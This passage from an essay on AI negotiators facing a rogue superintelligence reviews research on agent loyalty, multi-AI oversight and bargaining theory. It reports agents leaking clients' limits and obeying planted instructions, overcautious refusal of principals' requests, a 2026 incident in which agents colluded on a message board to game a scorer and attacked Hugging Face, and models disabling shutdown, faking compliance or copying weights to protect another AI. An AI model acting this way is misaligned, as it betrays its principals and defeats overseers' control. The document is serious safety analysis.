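A negotiator could also fail people even while trying to serve them. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide loyalty into two skills. An agent has to protect private information that its opponent could exploit, and it has to base its decisions on evidence its principal has authorised, whatever the opponent tells it. To test the first skill, they had a language model read an agent's reply and try to reconstruct the principal's private facts. To test the second, they added manipulated material to the agent's evidence and checked whether the agent still chose the option that the original evidence supported.

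General ability didn't guarantee that a model could keep secrets or resist manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a tenant's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. It also changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about how much ready cash the client needed. After small models practised against a language model, their rate of leaks in a single reply fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and their decisions became up to 29 points more accurate. But the opponent didn't learn during the training, and a superintelligence could try a form of manipulation that nobody had thought to train against.

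People would find it very hard to notice that the rogue AI had persuaded their negotiator, because the negotiator would sincerely report that the deal was good. Even a perfect lie detector would detect no lie.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how well language models bargain for someone else in ordinary disputes over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits. Liu told each model the worst terms its client would accept, which offers it had to check with the client first and, in many cases, private facts to protect. The other side was a scripted program that improved its offers when given good evidence, but offered exactly the client's limit once a model revealed it. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, through 1,435 scenarios each.

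| What the models did | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality | 6–75% |
| Revealed the client's limit | 2–80% |
| Accepted terms worse than the limit | 1–26% |
| Took a step that needed approval without getting it | 2–23% |
| Followed an instruction planted in the other side's message | 5–57% of the cases that had one |

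In one case, the model with the highest success rate asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but mentioned that its client would settle for $145, which is what she got. Liu scored deals on a scale from 0, the worst that the client would accept, to 1, the best that a faithful agent could get. A simple rule-based program averaged 0.70, but its score fell to 0 when Liu added one sentence that revealed the client's limit. The best language model averaged 0.32. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved a breach of at least one duty to the client.

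The models also had trouble following changed instructions. When a client tightened her limit partway through, 13% of the later agreements satisfied only the old limit. Liu tried a software guard on one model, and it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the model kept revealing secrets. If a government insisted on approving every concession, its AI might still reveal secrets too.

These are mostly failures of skill rather than betrayals, and more capable models may avoid them. Liu's models had at most 120 billion weights and did little or no extended reasoning. The scripted program exploited every limit a model revealed, which current language models often fail to do, but it couldn't invent new tactics. We therefore can't infer from these results how often an AI close to superintelligence would make such mistakes, or how well it would cope with a more capable opponent.

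Telling a model what to keep secret helps only somewhat. In the *MAGPIE* (2025) negotiations, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of the private information even when its instructions marked what was private, compared with 35.1% when it had to infer this.

Making a model more guarded can also lead it to refuse its own principal's legitimate requests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that nine of 13 leading models harmed their principal's interests in at most about 20% of cases. Three did so in more than half, mainly through such refusals. Li and Shi tried special prompts and training, but reducing either leaks or refusals increased the other. Their test has just 75 items, and Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes. Still, an overcautious negotiator could do damage in peace talks, for example by withholding a fact the other side needed before it would agree.

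### Many AIs instead of one

If people can't be sure of any single AI, they might arrange many AIs so that they don't have to trust any of them, as Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. To refute Yudkowsky's argument about collusion, Drexler only has to show that some arrangements would prevent collusion.

He would divide a large task among AIs with separate roles. Some compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, advised by other AIs that compete to find its flaws. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, and other systems monitor those agents and report to people. An AI that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards has little opportunity to conspire.

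Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder, and talks with a rogue AI would satisfy only some of them.

| | What makes collusion harder | Talks with a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| AIs involved | Many | People can use as many reviewers as they can run |
| Effect of one defector | The plot fails | One honest reviewer could expose a bribe, if it recognised it |
| Histories and goals | Different | People would need models from several developers |
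| Communication | Limited channels | The rogue AI's messages have to reach the negotiator |
| Decisions | Single moves that others can barely observe | Many rounds, with each side watching the other |
| Knowledge of the situation | Not shared | Reviewers need much of it to judge a treaty |

Suppose ten AIs read each message from the rogue AI, and each has a 30% chance of spotting and reporting a hidden bribe. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If they are copies of one model and always miss the same things, all ten will miss it 70% of the time. Developers train leading models on much of the same text, so even models from different companies may miss the same bribes. Ten reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly objects to 5% of honest messages, again independently, at least one will object to about 40% of them.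 People would then have to decide which objections to take seriously.

Limiting memory also has a drawback, because a reviewer that sees only one message can't detect a trick that the rogue AI has spread over fifty. The negotiator itself has to remember what both sides have said and plan several moves ahead, which makes it the kind of AI that Drexler's design is meant to avoid. His argument is mainly about systems that answer questions, and he assumes that people can restrict the information those systems receive. People could filter a rogue AI's messages, but they couldn't remove every hidden meaning without also losing some of the content.

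A superintelligent reviewer might also guess that others like it existed and cooperate with them without communicating. Drexler answers that it would also realise that some of the other systems had different goals and were assigned to catch it, so collusion would be a bad gamble. This seems right if the systems are different, but people would have to build them before the emergency. His design is probably more useful for preparing defences and checking draft treaties than for conducting the talks.

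### Agents that helped each other

The most detailed evidence of AIs colluding outside a staged experiment comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents discovered each other and set up a message board. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did next.

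About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to fool the automated scorer into passing them. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. The agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would help everyone else but would probably make them fail their own tasks. The agents developed rules for sharing tools, though they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

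About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board during one stage of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

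Having large numbers of agents, the first of Drexler's conditions, clearly didn't prevent this collusion. But the agents were very similar. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They took the same test and were trying to beat the same scorer, so one agent's success didn't hurt the others. Agents with impossible tasks also had little to lose by helping. According to an OpenAI researcher, the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a rogue AI and a defending AI from different developers would collude, since those two AIs would be rivals for the same prize. It is better evidence that AIs can find ways to communicate when their developer believes it has isolated them, and Drexler's reviewers could do the same.

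The investigation shows how hard it can be to check what AIs have done. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators didn't notice the agents lying but couldn't rule it out. People who used one AI to check another's peace talks would face the same uncertainty, with an opponent trying much harder to deceive them.

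### Protecting another AI

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested more directly whether a model would side with another AI against its user. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes their scenario, in which a fictional company orders Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. Nobody tells Gemini to protect the other AI. It learns only that the two have interacted before.

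According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested, from six developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, took some action to protect another AI. Some deliberately introduced errors into their work, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or copied the other AI's weights elsewhere. They did this even when they recognised that the other AI had been uncooperative, but more often when it had cooperated, at rates of up to 99%.

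According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Humanity's main threat against a rogue AI would be to delete it, so a negotiator with either tendency might concede too much to prevent this, even without a bribe. But the highest rates don't show how the models behave in general, and the scenarios were artificial. If the models are imitating people, a superintelligence with different training might not behave this way.

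### Cooperation in high-stakes games

A defending AI also has to know when to cooperate with an opponent. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios with serious consequences, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the main tests, each model played against itself. The models chose the action best for both sides together 61% of the time.

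The models cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, but the rate varied widely between them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. When different models played each other, the overall score was 6 points lower on average. The models also cooperated far less when the researchers removed the story from the dilemmas and left only the payoffs, defecting about 91% of the time.

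These scores don't measure loyalty. A model gets credit for choosing what is best for the two players, but in talks with a rogue AI, what is best for the two AIs might leave people with nothing. The scenarios also involve a single choice, not weeks of bargaining in which one side could grow stronger. If a current model's behaviour depends this much on wording, its score is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do.

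Cobben and colleagues also changed the rules for six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, but humanity and a rogue AI would struggle to find a mediator they both trusted. Other changes sometimes made outcomes worse, particularly in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Without any agreement, both drove straight on in 6% of cases. This rose to 26% when they could exchange messages and 38% when they could sign a contract, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often kept going.

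## Whether readiness to bargain invites threats

Even a loyal negotiator could put people in more danger if the rogue AI learned that those people were ready to make concessions. An AI with no use for a region's power stations might seize them just to bargain over their return.

Suppose the rogue AI has seized the power stations and offers to return them in exchange for a data centre. If it took them because it needed the electricity, the offer is a trade. If it took them only to get something for their return, the offer is extortion, which means causing or threatening harm only to get something for stopping or refraining. An AI that needed the electricity would have taken the stations even if nobody could offer anything for them, whereas an extortionist would have left them alone.

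People can't observe what the AI would have done, and an extortionist could disguise its motive by using some of the electricity. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann writes that it is quite difficult to tell threats from trades that benefit both sides, and that teaching AIs to do so reliably may be a critical problem.

Bargaining can also reward an AI for becoming more harmful. In the example from Fearon's model where the rogue AI has a 60% chance of winning, an equal split of the gains from peace gives it 0.65 of everything. If it prepares a disease that would double people's losses from a war to 0.4 without improving its own chances, its share rises to 0.75.

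### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

Suppose the rogue AI threatens to black out a city unless people give it a data centre. The data centre is worth 10 to the AI, and people lose 10 by giving it up. If people refuse, the AI carries out the threat, which costs it 4 and costs people 100. If people give in with probability a, the AI expects to gain

10a − 4(1 − a),

which is positive when a is above 4/14, or about 29%. People can therefore refuse most demands and still make threats profitable. If they give in 60% of the time, the AI gains 4.4 per threat on average and has a reason to make more.

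If the AI were sure that people would never give in, it would have no reason to threaten them. But a policy of refusal works only if the AI believes it before making the threat. Once it has made the threat, people lose 10 by giving in and may lose 100 by refusing, so giving in looks better whenever they think the AI is more than 10% likely to follow through. The AI can work this out too, so it may doubt that people will stick to their policy.

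People who expected more than ten demands would lose less by refusing once than by giving in each time, if that refusal ended the threats for good. But if the AI had threatened to release an engineered disease, they might not survive the refusal.

People face the same problem when they threaten the AI. A rogue AI that has bound itself never to give in won't respond to a threat of deletion.

### The race to commit first

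People could make a refusal believable by binding themselves to it early, but the rogue AI could also bind itself early to carrying out its threats. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that disaster can follow when they commit too soon, even if they aren't greedy. In one of his examples, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullies, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

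The game of Chicken shows how the race works. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Defending AI stands firm | Defending AI gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Rogue AI stands firm** | −9 each | Rogue AI 5, defending AI 1 |
| **Rogue AI gives way** | Rogue AI 1, defending AI 5 | 3 each |

If the rogue AI visibly commits to standing firm, the defending AI can get −9 by also standing firm or 1 by giving way. It gives way, and the rogue AI gets 5. The defending AI could have got the 5 by committing first. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, each gets −9, the worst outcome for both.

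Two AIs can both commit without either making a mistake in its reasoning. Let r be the probability one AI assigns to the other committing at the same moment. If it commits, its expected payoff is 5(1 − r) − 9r. Suppose that if it waits, it gives way to a committed opponent and gets 1, and otherwise the two settle for 3 each. Its expected payoff from waiting is then r + 3(1 − r), so committing is better whenever r is below 1/6. If each AI puts the probability at 10%, each expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and both get −9.

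AIs might be more prone to such races than people. A president who vows to fight can usually back down, but an AI might make backing down impossible by rewriting its own code or building a successor. Thinking faster doesn't remove the problem, because each AI still needs time to check what the other has done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do this before either learns that the other has. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the demands proved incompatible, but it might worry that its opponent would exploit the promise by demanding more. As in DiGiovanni's model, an AI might even refuse to learn about its opponent's commitments until it had made its own, so that the opponent would gain nothing by committing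 first.

### When rational AIs would still fight

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's explanations of war to advanced AIs. The causes it lists include private information, a lack of credible commitment, and miscoordination, such as when AIs make incompatible commitments. AIs that can inspect each other's code may be able to solve the first two problems, but they would still sometimes have to commit before knowing what others had committed to.

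Better technology for making promises could lead to more conflict, because it also makes threats more credible. An AI may make more threats if it expects its opponents to believe them. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the same trade-off for AIs that can read each other's code. Such AIs might find aggressive commitments more attractive, but they could also verify cooperative ones.

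Clifton also doubts that AIs would always adopt the solutions in time. An AI might be able to design a more transparent successor but fall dangerously behind its rivals while doing so. AIs might also be able to start a destructive war well before they could reassure each other.

Some AIs might not mind fighting much. One could be spiteful, or so unforgiving that it would rather punish its opponent forever than accept its second choice. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI would lose nothing by fighting, but even mild spite would leave fewer acceptable deals. In the example from Fearon's model, the rogue AI would normally accept half of everything. If it disliked people having a unit of resources half as much as it liked having one itself, it would refuse any share below 0.6. Developers could accidentally create a spiteful AI by selecting the AIs that did best relative to their opponents,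 since an AI can also improve its relative score by making its opponent do worse.

One possible remedy Clifton mentions is Yudkowsky's proposal for AIs that disagree about what is fair. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and the defending AI considers 5 each fair but the rogue AI demands 6. The defending AI accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the rogue AI can expect slightly less than 5 and gains nothing by asking for more than the defending AI thinks is fair. But about one time in six they reach no deal, which is a serious risk if the alternative is war with a superintelligence.

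### Giving the threat a harmless target

Another remedy is to make threats harmless when they fail. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that people give an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what people really value. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it a year later.

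In Baumann's example, Alice worries about death threats, so she makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her, and if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she survives.

In the blackout example, people could train the defending AI to act as if a simulation of clouds were as bad as a blackout. The rogue AI could then threaten to waste computing power on simulating clouds. Suppose it would lose 4 by doing this, the same as by causing the blackout.

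| | Rogue AI, either threat | People, blackout threat | People, cloud threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defending AI gives in** | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Defending AI refuses and the rogue AI follows through** | −4 | −100 | 0 |

If the defending AI gives in to both threats 60% of the time, the rogue AI's expected payoff is 4.4 either way. People's expected loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 from a blackout threat but only 6 from a cloud threat. The surrogate goal removes the harm people suffer when the defending AI refuses, but it doesn't prevent extortion, because they still give up the data centre just as often.

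The rogue AI must not lose by threatening clouds instead of the city. Suppose the defending AI gives in to cloud threats only 30% of the time, because clouds hurt nobody. The rogue AI's expected payoff from a cloud threat is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so it goes back to threatening the city. Baumann adds that if a surrogate goal made threats less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting it by targeting something those people really cared about. If it made threats more profitable, people would face more of them.

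He therefore wants the change to be as close to neutral as possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk would slightly favor the switch by choosing a surrogate threat that is a little easier to carry out. If simulating the clouds reduced the rogue AI's payoff by 3.9, its expected payoff would be 4.44, which would give it a small reason to switch.

Such fine adjustment may not be possible. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann (2018) points out that neither side may know exactly how attractive each threat is. A rogue AI might also raise the stakes by threatening both to simulate clouds and to cause a blackout. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that the threatener could threaten to simulate more clouds instead.

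The defending AI should also care only about clouds that someone simulates to carry out a threat, so that it doesn't waste effort stopping weather forecasters from simulating clouds. Once the AI had this goal, it would have a reason to hide or remove it, because others could now threaten it with clouds. People would have to announce the goal and fix it in place beforehand.

### A test on language models

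Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They prepared 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend a sum on spreading rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same sum of its own money in the surrogate version. The researchers also wrote pointless threats to check that the models didn't start giving in to everything.

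The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model had to give in to a threat or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

They tried three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which they did only with GPT-3.5. The third used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.

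| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when no threat is present |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three prompts | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

The right-hand column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4 didn't have this problem. The other two methods had little or no effect on test scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three prompts overall, though GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

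Before testing this, the researchers had to change how the models responded to ordinary threats. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The experiment shows that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that it responds sensibly to either. It also had no opponent who could choose which threat to make, so it doesn't show that surrogate goals redirect threats. One advantage of the three-prompt method is that the model isn't told the threat is harmless before it decides, though a more capable AI might guess.

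### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

Surrogate goals are one way to make a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no party worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to claim the desert or keep the army at home for defence. If both claim it, they fight a devastating war.

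The countries could instead tell their commissions not to send armies, and to send only a leader if they decide to claim the desert. The commissions must treat the outcome where both countries claim it as if it were as bad as the war. They then face the same choice as before and should make the same claims, but if both claim the desert, nobody gets killed.

A rogue AI that expected its opponent to give way would reject an agreement to share the oil instead of going to war. Suppose the AIs in the game of Chicken agreed to take 3 each whenever both stood firm. Each would then always stand firm. If the other gave way, standing firm would get it 5 instead of 3, and if the other stood firm, it would get 3 instead of 1. Both would therefore always end up with 3, whereas the rogue AI expected to get 5 without the agreement.

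Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, the negotiators still count a clash as −9, even if it really leaves the two sides they represent with 0 each. They stand firm as often as they otherwise would, and whatever happens, neither side does worse than it would have under its original instructions. The two sides don't have to agree on a fair division or estimate how likely a clash was.

This guarantee assumes that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse than an alternative no matter what the other negotiator does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It also assumes that their instructions are public and binding, and that each side's new instructions apply only if the other side adopts matching ones. The negotiators must also have no interests that conflict with those of the side they represent, so the guarantee doesn't cover a disloyal defending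 AI.

The two sides also need something harmless to replace the clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study improvements in which the sides let a harmless game decide what they do and pay each other according to the result. They find none for the game of Chicken above, because every outcome except the clash already gives the two sides a combined 6. They show that an outsider could make an improvement possible by buying a contract that pays out if both stand firm in the harmless game. But it is hard to see who the outsider would be in a conflict between humanity and a rogue superintelligence.

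*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes another version, in which the parties renegotiate after their demands clash. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's illustration, two agents are deciding whose values to give a new AI. One demands 50%, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They keep these demands but add a second step, in which each proposes that both attempt a takeover without the device. If the proposals match, they do that instead. They could also simulate a war and honour the result. According to the center, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each would choose to take part in an arrangement that left it no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands.

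### Whether a rogue AI would accept

A rogue AI might well accept such an arrangement, since it would do no worse and might avoid a damaging fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees no clear incentive for a misaligned AI to sabotage research on safe Pareto improvements, because these improvements are designed to benefit every party.

Even so, each side might worry that the other would bargain harder once failure did less harm. People who knew that a refusal would lead only to simulated clouds might tell their AI to refuse more often. The center expects parties to join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. Each AI could ensure this by demanding what it would have demanded if the other had stayed out. The rogue AI would then have to verify how the defending AI, a neural network, would have behaved in a situation that never arose. The two sides might also have to bargain over which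 improvement to adopt.

Some promises require less inspection. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what happened, such as a promise not to take certain actions. But if a superintelligence broke a promise not to use a weapon, people might find out too late to do anything about it.

A rogue AI could also ignore the defending AI's surrogate goal and threaten the government, whose officials would still care about the city and not about clouds. If officials had to approve every concession, as a safeguard against a disloyal negotiator, the rogue AI would have a good reason to threaten a blackout. To get the full benefit of a surrogate goal, people would have to let the defending AI decide what to concede, or bind themselves to respond to cloud threats as the defending AI would.

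The center says that surrogate goals arguably work only if people adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so developers would probably have to prepare them before an emergency. Otherwise, the developers' own safety rules might prevent an AI from adopting one. For example, the rules might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might kill everyone who could approve. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when an AI can't check in with humans, and thinks this would add little risk. But a disloyal AI might use the exception as an excuse to change its goals in other ways.

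Surrogate goals protect people only from threats. A rogue AI that destroys a city because it wants the land isn't demanding anything, so giving the defending AI a surrogate goal, such as hating simulated clouds, wouldn't divert the attack. Renegotiation could still help if both sides wanted to avoid a war, but a rogue AI that expected to win within an hour would gain very little by agreeing to it.
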